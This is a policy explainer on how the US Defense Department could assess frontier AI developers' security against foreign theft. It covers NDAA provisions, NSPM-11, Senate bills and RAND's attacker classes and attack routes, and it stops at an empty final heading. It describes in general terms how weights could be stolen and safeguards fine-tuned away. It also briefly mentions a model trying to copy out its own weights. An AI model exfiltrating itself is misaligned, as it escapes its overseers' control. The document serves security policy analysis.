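# How the US Defense Department could evaluate AI developers' security and keep sensitive models from foreign adversaries

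## What is being protected, from whom, and by which offices?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The leading American ones, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are private firms that largely decide for themselves how to guard their models. Foreign governments have reasons to want what these firms hold, whether to use it, copy it, or learn how to build the same thing. In December 2024, Congress made protecting these models partly the Defense Department's responsibility. A clause in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law, assigned the work to a committee of senior defence officials called the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Governing Council (CDAO Governing Council). The committee must identify AI models that could endanger national security in an adversary's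 hands and devise ways to keep them from adversaries.

The clause, available in ETO AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 225*, doesn't name any adversaries. A related provision in the next year's law bars the department from acquiring or using certain AI systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. China gets most of the attention because it has capable AI companies that could use stolen material.

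### How a frontier model is made and served

A frontier model is a large neural network, made up of many layers of connected simple processing units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, which is set during training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, describes the stages of training. Developers first collect and clean text, images and other data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model with selected examples and rewards for good outputs, and the model also learns to refuse dangerous requests.

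Customers of a closed model never receive its weights. The developer stores the weights and runs the model on servers it owns or rents, and sends back answers through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software submit requests. Because every request passes through the developer's systems, the developer can log it, block it or close the account behind it. The developer of an open-weight model gives up this control by publishing the weights for anyone to download.

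Weights are expensive to produce. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the policy research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now several generations old. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing by comparison, and the copy works exactly as well as the original. The file is large (terabytes, even in 2024), which makes an unauthorised transfer easier to spot.

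According to RAND, a thief who had the weights would need only two more things: the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), which the thief might infer from the weights, and computing power to run the model. RAND estimated that running it would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), but this assumes the hardware is already available. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, notes that the Chinese company Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips working together to run its open-weight model Kimi K3. That would be a minor expense for a state but might be a significant one for a small criminal group, so stolen weights matter most in the hands of those who already have data centres.

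Whoever holds the weights can also remove the safeguards. Some are separate programs that screen requests and answers on the developer's servers, and a thief leaves those behind. Others are refusals that post-training has built into the weights, and a modest amount of further training on harmful examples can undo them. Removing dangerous material from the training data beforehand works better. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which it was ten times as effective against such retraining as defences added afterwards, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities. But a developer has to do this before the weights leave its control, because it can't recall or repair the copies afterwards.

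### What an adversary might want

A model's weights are the obvious target because they give an adversary a working model at once. As of December 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of anyone stealing a model's weights. Thefts may have gone unreported, since a competent intelligence service tries to avoid detection and a company that has lost its most valuable file would be reluctant to disclose it. RAND did count at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

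Algorithmic secrets are a developer's unpublished methods, code and experimental results, which let it train a better model for the same money. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), counts improvements at every stage: network design and data handling before and during pre-training, post-training techniques, and ways to make a finished model run faster or answer better. It cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, someone with this year's methods needs roughly a third of the chips that last year's methods required. The estimate covers both published and secret methods, so it shows what good methods are worth in general but is only a weak guide to the value of any one firm's secrets.

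Still, it explains why a country short of advanced chips would want them. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, matched leading American models on several benchmarks in its V3 and R1 models with about a tenth of the computing power, partly through better methods. (Its often-quoted figure of $5.6 million covers only the final training run of V3. Analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.)

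A stolen method is useful in a different way from a stolen model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a post-training technique that uses people's preferences to make a model more helpful. A spy who obtained it before publication would have had no model to run, but the spy's employer could have improved every language model it trained from then on. The employer would also have needed chips, data and good engineers. Without them, the secret would have been useful mainly to sell or pass on.

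Methods are also harder to secure than weights. Weights are stored on a limited number of servers, while methods are recorded in code, documents and chat messages, and known to everyone who works with them. Participants in RAND's workshop remarked that an idea as important as the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

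Raw training data matter less. As RAND observed in 2024, developers often scrape them from public sources or buy them from commercial suppliers, and a determined rival can do the same. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues class the methods for selecting and cleaning the data as algorithmic secrets.

Knowledge of what a model can do is the least tangible asset, but it has become the most topical because of events at the end of 2026. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the government of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work, and some intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* (CBS News) raises the same possibility about any code-breaking algorithms the companies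 discover. A thief would not need the model, because a few pages of mathematics would be enough. Even if a rival's cryptographers learned only that a particular system had a weakness, they would know where to look.

Officials already treat some information of this kind as secret. A June 2026 executive order, described in the National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, provides for a classified process to measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The results of these tests also need to be protected.

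### Four ways to get it

The most obvious threat is theft, in which an intruder breaks into the systems of a developer or one of its suppliers, or an employee with authorised access copies files. Moving data out of a protected system in this way is called exfiltration. It is the only route to the weights of a closed model.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. An adversary can collect those outputs without breaking in, by opening accounts and asking questions as customers do. The resulting model imitates some of the stronger model's abilities without having its weights. Securing the developer's servers against intrusion does not prevent this, because the developer provides the outputs through its normal service.

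Adversaries can also use the open-weight models and papers that developers publish. Once a model is public, there is no point in securing the remaining copies, as RAND noted. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks, and many of the strongest open-weight models come from China. A developer that secures its weights is therefore protecting a lead over publicly available models, and that lead may be short. It could still matter a great deal if the newest abilities are the dangerous ones.

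A foreign government can also get information through a developer's researchers by hiring them, paying or pressuring them while they stay in their jobs, or getting them talking at a conference. The 20 specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged human intelligence threats highly feasible for attackers at every level of skill and funding. This is expert opinion rather than a count of incidents, but it is plausible because researchers know some of what needs protecting. Some of this activity is espionage, but some is the ordinary movement of staff between employers, which is much harder to object to.

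Adversaries can combine these routes. A recruited employee may copy the weights. A stolen post-training method may greatly improve an open-weight model that the adversary downloaded legally. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out such methods as a concern because a small team has the resources to apply them.

### Security, safety and the military's own AI

Discussions of AI and defence can easily confuse a developer's security with a model's safety. Security concerns whether outsiders or disloyal insiders can get at the developer's model weights, methods and results. Safety concerns how the model behaves in use, such as whether it helps someone build a weapon or acts against its operator's wishes. A foreign intelligence service could still steal a model that refuses every dangerous request if the server holding it is poorly secured. Most safety measures depend on security because they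 assume that the developer still controls the model.

Testing a model also does not show how hard it would be to steal. Government evaluators often work with versions whose safeguards the developer has reduced or removed, as CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, said in May 2026 when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Such tests do give a good idea of what a thief would obtain.

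The military's own use of AI is a separate subject with its own law. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, for example, has provisions on the security of AI models that the department uses. Even if the department protected its own systems perfectly, an adversary could still steal the same model from the company that built it.

AI developers probably cannot protect their models from foreign states alone. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Security Priorities* that developers face threats from states that no single company can handle. They drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. They want the government to share classified threat intelligence, help pay for protection that makes no commercial sense for one firm, and support staff vetting. Several of them work for Irregular, which sells security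 assessments to AI developers, and they disclose that their recommendations could bring it business. Their point about states does not depend on their word, though, because few private firms in any industry can expect to hold off a major intelligence service that has made them a priority.

### The offices

Eight public bodies come up repeatedly.

| Body | Where it sits | What it does |
|---|---|---|
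| Defense Department | Cabinet department | Runs the armed forces and the five bodies listed next |
| CDAO Governing Council | Defense Department | Oversees policy on the department's AI; has the duty to assess models that adversaries might obtain |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Defense Department | Intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks |
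| AI Security Center (AISC) | NSA | Works with companies and agencies on protecting AI systems |
| Cyber Command | Defense Department | Defends military networks and conducts cyber operations against foreign opponents |
| Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | Defense Department | Vets people for security clearances and oversees companies that hold classified contracts |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Commerce Department | Tests AI models under voluntary agreements with developers |
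| Bureau of Industry and Security | Commerce Department | Administers export controls |

Some of these names are changing. The Defense Department has used "Department of War" as a secondary title since a September 2025 executive order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The House voted in July 2026 to make the new name official, according to the Associated Press's *House votes for Department of War renaming* (2026), but in October the Pentagon was still pressing Congress to write it into law, according to UA.News' *Pentagon urges Congress to enshrine Department of War name*.

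The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* reports that on 13 November 2026 the department renamed the office of its chief digital and AI officer the Super Intelligence Office. This followed a presidential order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language. The order does not change statutes, so the Governing Council keeps the name Congress gave it. CAISI has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most writing about it uses the older name.

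The bodies differ considerably in capacity. The council is a committee, and the law requires it to hold only two meetings a year, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Section 1521*. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 but has a budget of only $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

The NSA is far larger and has recently taken a central role. Its director decides which models are labelled a "covered frontier model" under the June 2026 order, and its deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to all of them, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. According to VandeHei, the agency already examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and sometimes delays them. This oversight concerns the models, while the companies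 still mostly handle the defences around them and, as VandeHei also points out, secure and police themselves.

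## What has the Defense Department been told to do?

Section 225 of the fiscal 2025 NDAA adds one item to the CDAO Governing Council's list of duties. The council must look for risks in both AI models and "advanced artificial intelligence technologies", and develop strategies to prevent "unauthorized access and usage" of "potent" models by adversary countries. It must also recommend legislative or administrative action on AI to Congress and the relevant agencies. ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the full text of Section 225.

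Congress defined neither "potent" nor the level of risk that would count, so the council has to define both. The duty to identify risks extends to models that the department doesn't use, and "technologies" could easily include training methods as well as finished models. The duty to develop strategies covers only models and only adversary countries. Read literally, it leaves out stolen algorithmic secrets and criminal groups that steal a model for their own use. The word "unauthorized" also seems to exclude a Chinese company that downloads an open-weight model, because the developer permits the download. Distillation is harder to classify, because a customer with a valid account may still be breaking the developer's terms of use.

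The clause sets no deadline, provides no money or staff, and gives the council no power to demand anything from a company. To assess a closed model, the council would have to rely on what the developer volunteers and what other offices, such as the NSA and CAISI, have already found. The clause also doesn't require the council to publish its assessments or report on a fixed schedule, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge its progress. Keeping the findings secret makes sense because a list of the models most worth stealing would help a thief, but a confidential report to the defense committees would have avoided that problem.

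The committee's most useful power may be making recommendations, because it can't compel anyone but can ask Congress for the authority to do so.

### The fiscal 2026 defence law

The next NDAA, enacted on 18 December 2025, is more specific. Four of its sections relate to the security of AI models, and three of those set deadlines.

| Section | Subject | Whom it binds | Deadline | Who gets the result |
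|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Security policy for the department's AI | The department | Policy by 16 June 2026; report by 31 August 2026 | House and Senate armed services committees |
| 1513 | Security framework for AI contractors | The department, then its AI contractors | Progress update by 16 June 2026; no date for the framework itself | Congressional defence committees |
| 1533 | Team to assess the department's AI models | The department | Team by 1 June 2026; framework by 1 June 2027; assessments by 1 January 2028 | Congressional defence committees |
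| 6601 | Guidance on protecting AI from theft by foreign states | The NSA | None | Agencies, researchers and companies that the NSA's director selects |

Only section 6601 requires publication, and the NSA may classify even that material. The other results go to congressional committees, so the public might not learn of a missed deadline unless a member of Congress or a reporter raised it.

Section 1513 matters most to developers because it is the only section that would bind private companies. Under ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the secretary of defense must write a security framework and then amend the department's contracting rules, or do something similar, so that contractors have to follow it. The framework applies to any company with a contract or other agreement to develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. Congress set no date for either step, so the obligation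 on companies begins only when the department finishes the rules.

The framework must cover theft, tampering, insider threats, supply chain weaknesses, and how contractors monitor their systems and report incidents. The secretary must match the level of protection to the harm that theft or tampering would cause, starting with the most capable systems. For these, the strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of national security systems, which are the government's own computer systems for uses such as intelligence, military command and classified information. Commercial software companies normally need far less protection than this.

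Congress also told the secretary to tailor the rules narrowly and to weigh their security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. A department in a hurry to get new models could use those instructions to keep the top tier very small. Contractors may find much of the framework familiar, since the secretary must build as far as possible on existing schemes such as CMMC, the department's certification of contractors' cyber defences.

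Under the definitions in section 1513, once the department acquires an AI system, the rules can cover the model's weights, its source code, the data and methods used to develop it, including algorithmic secrets, and the software used to evaluate it. Because the rules apply only to systems the department has acquired, they would not cover a developer's newest, unreleased model until the department bought it, though that may be the model a foreign service wants most. Some protection would probably extend to it anyway, because a company is likely to keep its old and new models on the same networks and to use many of the same methods for both.

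Sections 1512 and 1533 concern the department's own AI. The policy required by section 1512 must address attacks such as tampering with a model, tricking it with hidden instructions, and extracting its abilities through queries, according to ETO AGORA. The department must then report to Congress any further authority, money or legislation it needs to carry out the policy. This gives it a second way to make such requests, though only for the models it uses.

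The assessment team under section 1533 has much of what the Governing Council lacks. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) lists a leader (the chief digital and AI officer), members from across the armed forces, dates, and a briefing to Congress within 30 days of each milestone. The team's framework must include security requirements and documentation of how developers made their models. It must also let the department rely on other agencies' assessments, so the department could use CAISI's tests instead of repeating them.

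However, the team's job is to help the department develop and buy AI quickly, and it assesses only models that the department uses or is considering. The department must assess a system by 2028 if it has at least 500 users a year and is tied to important information systems. These criteria do not include how much a foreign government would gain from a model. The team could therefore assess every major system in the department very well without addressing the question that Congress gave the council in section 225.

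Testing developers' defences would require skilled attackers, and the same law partly protects those the department already has. According to the Congressional Research Service, section 1507 requires the secretary to send Congress a certification before eliminating certain cyber assessment units or red teams that support the testing of the department's own programmes.

### The NSA's guidance and the playbook behind it

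Section 6601 is the closest in subject to section 225. It requires the NSA's director to develop guidance for defending AI from theft by hostile states, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025). The guidance must identify weaknesses specific to AI and the parts of the supply chain or development process that would help an adversary make progress if it obtained them. It must also set out ways to detect attacks and recover from them. The director may work with companies and researchers on a voluntary basis and may provide them with computing power. Companies don't have to follow the guidance or let the NSA inspect anything.

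An earlier bill had asked for considerably more. ETO AGORA's *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025) contains a proposal from June 2025 for an "AI Security Playbook", which the NSA would write through its AI Security Center. Congress had not enacted the bill by January 2026, but section 6601 covers much of the same ground. The differences are telling:

- The bill would have required a first report after 90 days and a final one after 270, with a public version. Counting from the enactment of the fiscal 2026 law, the final report would have been due in mid-September 2026. Section 6601 has no timetable.
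- NSA staff would have had to interview experts, review developers' safety and security policies, and visit the places where developers build AI. They would also have had to work with a federally funded research centre that had studied how to secure models against states, a description that fits RAND. Section 6601 leaves all collaboration to the director's discretion.
- The bill defined theft to include the "exploitation of public interfaces", which would cover at least some distillation. Section 6601 doesn't define theft.
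- The NSA would have had to identify any level of security that a developer could reach only with substantial government involvement, and to describe a hypothetical project to build advanced AI in a highly secure government facility.

The last of these is the biggest loss. If developers can't keep out the most capable states by themselves, as Gekker and colleagues concluded, somebody has to work out when the government must step in and what it would do. The bill would have required the NSA to answer both questions in writing. It would have created no power to act on the answers, because its drafters specified that nothing in that part authorised regulation or enforcement. The NSA would also have had to visit developers' facilities, but the bill gave it no way to get in if a company refused.

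### The president's memorandum

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise*, a directive to the departments and agencies involved in national security. Most of it is about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster. But section 4(c) orders the secretaries of defense and energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA, through its AI Security Center, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced American AI, including against malicious distillation. They had 120 days, until 3 October.

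The memorandum suggests what these partnerships might involve:

- sharing threat intelligence
- joint red-team exercises
- help with vetting staff
- joint research on security that companies can't undertake alone
- better physical and cyber security for data centres
- technical support like that given to defence suppliers

This list is close to what Gekker and colleagues wanted from the government, but every item is optional. An agency could only send companies occasional threat bulletins and still say it had formed a partnership. A joint red-team exercise would be much more useful because it would directly test whether attackers could reach the weights. But companies have the most reason to refuse it, because the government would learn about their weaknesses.

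Unlike section 1513, the partnerships don't depend on a contract. They are the only measure here designed to involve the department in defending a developer that sells it nothing, and the developer must agree. A law firm's analysis on Mondaq also describes the effort as voluntary, but predicts that the government will turn the memorandum's broader policies into contract requirements.

The department, the NSA and the director of national intelligence had two other tasks with the same October deadline. They were to write a strategy setting baseline security practices for AI in the national security agencies, and to submit standard methods for testing AI, including ways to verify that "high-security AI systems" meet requirements. Both go to White House officials for review before publication, and the testing methods may never be published in full. A roadmap on computing, due a month earlier,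 was to include highly secure AI facilities and a test range. All of this is for the government's own use, but a method for checking a secure government AI system would be a sensible starting point for checking a developer's system.

The memorandum could also hinder closer cooperation, because it orders agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the administration's AI policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable or restrict an AI system that the armed forces depend on. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year, for instance for testing or sharing threat intelligence. But section 1513 no longer covers a developer that loses its contracts, so a dispute over something other than security could leave the government with less say over that developer's security.

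A memorandum is also easier to undo than a statute. NSPM-11 itself rescinded the memorandum President Biden issued on the same subject in October 2024.

### A developer that sells the department nothing

None of the provisions described so far lets the department inspect such a developer. Section 1513 covers only companies with an agreement, NSPM-11 relies on willing companies, and the other sections give instructions to officials. Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on frontier models, is also voluntary. Export controls and supply-chain designations give the government other leverage but are separate from these duties. Even for contractors, section 1513 gives the department no express right to enter a building or test a network. The department would have to write that right into the framework or individual contracts.

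The gap has practical consequences because the department has fallen out with Anthropic, one of the leading developers. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes how a dispute over limits on military use of the company's models escalated early in the year. In May the department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft but not Anthropic, to put AI on its classified networks. The dispute was still going on in October. Anthropic's models matter to national security whether or not the department buys them. VandeHei reported that Anthropic was one of the companies whose progress on code-breaking mathematics alarmed officials later in the year.

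Voluntary access may not be enough, because it lets the company decide what the government may look at and end the arrangement if the results are embarrassing. The developers with the weakest security may also be the least willing to have it checked. The argument for relying on consent is that developers have their own reasons to accept help, since they lose a great deal if a rival steals their weights, and that the NSA already sees unreleased models without any law that compels companies to show them.

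### Bills that would require more from contractors

Two Senate proposals would require AI contractors to tell the department much more about their security. Neither is law, and they would not apply to companies without a defense contract.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The bill would apply to any company that supplies the department with a frontier model, and it sets no threshold in dollars or computing power. The secretary of defense would designate the models based on their scale, capability, use or potential for misuse, after consulting the chief digital and AI officer and the secretary of commerce.

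These contractors would have 72 hours from discovery to report the theft of model weights or unauthorised access to them. Theft includes a model's attempt to copy out its own weights. The 72-hour limit would also apply to foreign attempts to obtain sensitive information (including through compromised staff), supply-chain compromises, and tampering with training data or safeguards. Contractors would have seven days to report serious vulnerabilities and newly discovered dangerous behaviour. The department would pass the reports to the AI Security Center and Cyber Command, among others, and notify Congress within a week.

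The reporting duty in S. 4656 would cover any model that the contractor develops or hosts, whether or not the department has bought it. If a spy copied a supplier's unreleased model, for example, the supplier would have to report the theft. This goes well beyond section 1513. But the bill would also restrict autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, which makes it much harder to pass. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists Gillibrand as the only sponsor and records that the Senate referred the bill to the Armed Services Committee the day she introduced it.

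Her second attempt is narrower and has a Republican partner, Jim Banks of Indiana. As Vincent reported on 8 October, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act (S. 5601) would cover companies whose AI deals with the department are worth $100 million or more. The 2025 contracts with four frontier developers were worth up to $200 million each, so they would meet the threshold if it applies to a contract's maximum value. A smaller developer with a very capable model could fall below it.

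The incident reporting deadlines are again 72 hours and seven days. The bill adds an ongoing requirement that companies disclose their security practices and who has access to model weights and training. Companies would have to certify at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate and complete. The department would have 180 days after enactment to write the regulations.

Regular disclosure of who can reach the weights would show the department where an insider could do the most damage. Incident reports can cover only the thefts that a company notices, and the 72 hours don't begin until it does. A firm with poor monitoring could therefore comply fully and report nothing. To check whether the reports were reliable, the department would need some way to test the company's defences independently.

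### The Senate's intelligence bill

The Senate's intelligence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027, S. 4615, would make the government responsible for more of the information sharing. Section 701 would create a three-year pilot programme in which the AI Security Center gives companies intelligence about foreign efforts to steal, copy or sabotage their AI. The Center would work out how to remove or declassify enough detail to make the intelligence usable, and could share classified material with company employees who hold security clearances.

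The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes the recipients as frontier AI developers. The bill's text, as published by the U.S. Congress, is narrower and covers only those who provide AI or the infrastructure behind it to the department or an intelligence agency. So a developer with no government customers wouldn't get the warnings either, although a foreign intelligence service would have just as much reason to attack it. The bill also requires each participant to be a "United States citizen", a term that normally applies to people rather than companies. The NSA could not exclude an eligible company for its political views.

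The programme could not set standards or best practices for AI development. This meant the NSA might warn a company that a foreign group was trying to steal its model weights, but it could not use the programme to make the company fix the weakness the group was exploiting.

Section 704 would have the AI Security Center give private and academic researchers a test-bed for AI security research, including tests of models before release. This could help build methods and expertise. But judging by the committee's summary, the test-bed would be used to test models, not the companies that guard them.

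The Senate Intelligence Committee approved the bill by 14 votes to 3 in May, according to Sen. Mark Warner's office (*Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026), and reported it to the full Senate in August. CyberScoop reported that the House Intelligence Committee has approved a separate version, so the two chambers would still have to agree on a text. They may do this through the annual defence bill (the NDAA), as they did with the fiscal 2025 intelligence bill.

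### The fiscal 2027 defence bill in December 2026

The House version of the new NDAA would set up a programme to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The programme would cover only the department's AI systems, both during development and in use. The bill would also create a framework to speed up the approval of new models, as MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reported in June.

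Members of Congress have proposed additions that deal with developers more directly. In June Representative Jackson of Texas offered an amendment that would give the secretary 180 days to issue guidance to AI contractors on espionage and insider threats (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The guidance would recommend how to vet staff, restrict access and watch for unusual behaviour. Under the amendment, no contractor would have to adopt any of it.

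In the Senate, Adam Schiff and Banks submitted an amendment on collaboration over adversarial threats and AI security risks. The Congressional Record shows that it was set aside for possible later consideration, which is the usual first step. A separate bill with a similar name, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), followed on 23 July. The amendment's definitions begin with the antitrust laws, which suggests that its sponsors want to let rival developers exchange warnings without fear of prosecution. That would fill a need, because an older law that set up voluntary sharing of cyber threat information expired on 30 January 2026, and in April Congress was still considering whether to renew it, according to the Congressional Research Service.

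None of this was law in early December. The House passed its NDAA on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, but a Senate vote to begin debate had failed eight days earlier, largely because Democrats objected to the war with Iran and the size of the budget. Staff still began negotiating a compromise in September. Lawyers at Holland & Knight, writing in Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), thought that a final vote was unlikely before December but that Congress would probably pass the bill. They also expected it to include provisions that can't pass on their own, which may be the contractor bills' best chance of becoming law. Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* described continuing arguments over the bill in early December, with government funding due to run out on the 11th.

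Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when the new members take their seats in January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers and have promised to scrutinize the Pentagon's contracts closely, so Gillibrand's proposals might do better the second time.

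## How could an adversary steal a model or the methods behind it?

Before testing developers' security, the Defense Department has to decide which attackers the developers should be able to stop. Security analysts do this with a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want, what access they start with, which methods they would use and how likely the defender is to notice. These factors affect each other. An employee may already have enough access to need no hacking skill, and someone who only wants to learn a training method doesn't have to get a huge model file past the company's monitoring.

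RAND's 2024 report on model weights identified five classes of attacker that threaten frontier developers and 38 routes they might take. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended this threat model to algorithmic secrets, keeping the five classes and revising the list of routes.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls the classes operational capacities, or OC1 to OC5, and defines each by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

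| Class | Comparable to | Budget | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill, working for several days | Up to $1,000 | A hobbyist who tries the same attack on many targets |
| OC2 | One capable professional with some tools already in place, working for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | An independent professional hacker |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals with major attack infrastructure, working for several months; also insiders | Up to $1 million | A well-known criminal hacking group, or a disgruntled employee |
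| OC4 | 100 specialists in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations, working for a year with a state's help | Up to $10 million | A routine operation by a foreign intelligence agency |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years | Up to $1 billion | One of the few top-priority operations of a leading cyber power |

The classes describe operations rather than organisations, so the same intelligence service might mount an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the leading cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most. The class a developer faces therefore depends partly on how badly a foreign government wants what the developer has. A company with a model that can find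 weaknesses in widely used encryption could easily be the target of an OC5 operation.

Insiders are hard to place on the scale. An employee has far less money and skill than a criminal syndicate but already has access that the syndicate would have to gain. RAND put both in OC3 because defending against either takes a similar investment. The defenses only partly overlap, so a developer could spend heavily on keeping out criminal hackers and still be badly exposed to its own staff. States can also recruit insiders, since each class includes the abilities of those below it.

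The budgets probably understate what states can do. RAND points out that analysts often estimate the difficulty of an attack from the cost of developing the tools from scratch. A state that has already built the tools can reuse them for much less. RAND cites a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and estimates that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on its cyber forces.

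### Routes into a developer

RAND's nine technical categories of attack can be grouped more simply as remote intrusion, stolen credentials, insiders, the supply chain, physical access, and partners and cloud hosts.

In a remote intrusion, an attacker exploits flaws in software or mistakes in how the company has set it up. Some flaws are zero-days, which the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. Others are specific to AI, such as inputs that cause a model to run an attacker's code. Other attackers use stolen credentials to log in as real users, then try to gain wider access. They usually get the credentials by tricking an employee or finding an exposed password.

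These two groups include the most common ways attackers gain access. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through internet-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or remote services, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. The figure covers only detected attacks, so it may be a poor guide to the methods of the best intelligence services.

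An adversary can bribe, extort, or seduce insiders, or get an agent hired. A foreign government can also pressure the company itself. Former employees are a risk because they take their knowledge with them, and current employees may unknowingly reveal something to a skilled questioner.

Supply chain attacks reach a company through the products it relies on. Most AI development uses a lot of open-source software, and the specialists Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even OC1 attackers could feasibly exploit that software. They considered tampering with hardware much harder for OC1 and OC2, because it requires physical access or relationships with manufacturers.

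Physical attacks range from planting a device in an office to an armed break-in. They overlap with surveillance, including wiretaps and the collection of signals that equipment gives off as it works. Experts from conventional cybersecurity questioned whether protection against the more exotic methods was worth the cost, while those from intelligence agencies mostly thought it essential against states. The intelligence specialists may be used to such protection, but they may also know of attacks that the others don't.

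An adversary could also steal a model from the developer's partners or cloud hosts. When a developer rents servers, its weights are on machines that another company maintains. A customer that runs a model on its own premises also has a copy, as the Defense Department could if it hosts models on its classified networks. Neither of the leaks RAND counted, at Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024, required a break-in, and a test limited to the developer's own network would have missed both. Meta had shared its model with approved researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer that had early access.

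The 2026 list has 44 routes in the same nine categories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues split and merged older entries and added six routes that matter mainly for stealing methods, including listening inside or outside the office, reading someone's screen, and drawing secrets out of people in conversation. The category that includes eavesdropping grew from three routes to nine, while the four categories that cover conventional hacking shrank from 15 to ten. Conventional hacking still matters just as much, but methods, unlike model weights, can also be stolen by listening.

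A real operation would normally combine several routes. An attacker might trick an employee into revealing a password, use the account to reach an internal network, and then exploit a software flaw to access the weights. Defenders who monitor their systems have a chance to notice the attack at each step.

RAND also rated how feasible each route was for each class, on a scale from 1 to 5. It drew on interviews with 32 specialists, including 14 staff at frontier AI companies and six government security officials, and on workshops where they discussed the scores. Each score roughly estimates the chance that one operation could succeed by that route against an average technology company with basic security. The chance should be lower against a well-guarded developer, but a state can try many times. Eight of the 38 routes were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so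 a company could defend itself well against criminals without preparing for those eight.

The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, so the scores are least certain for the attackers the department has most reason to worry about.

### The public record of espionage and breaches

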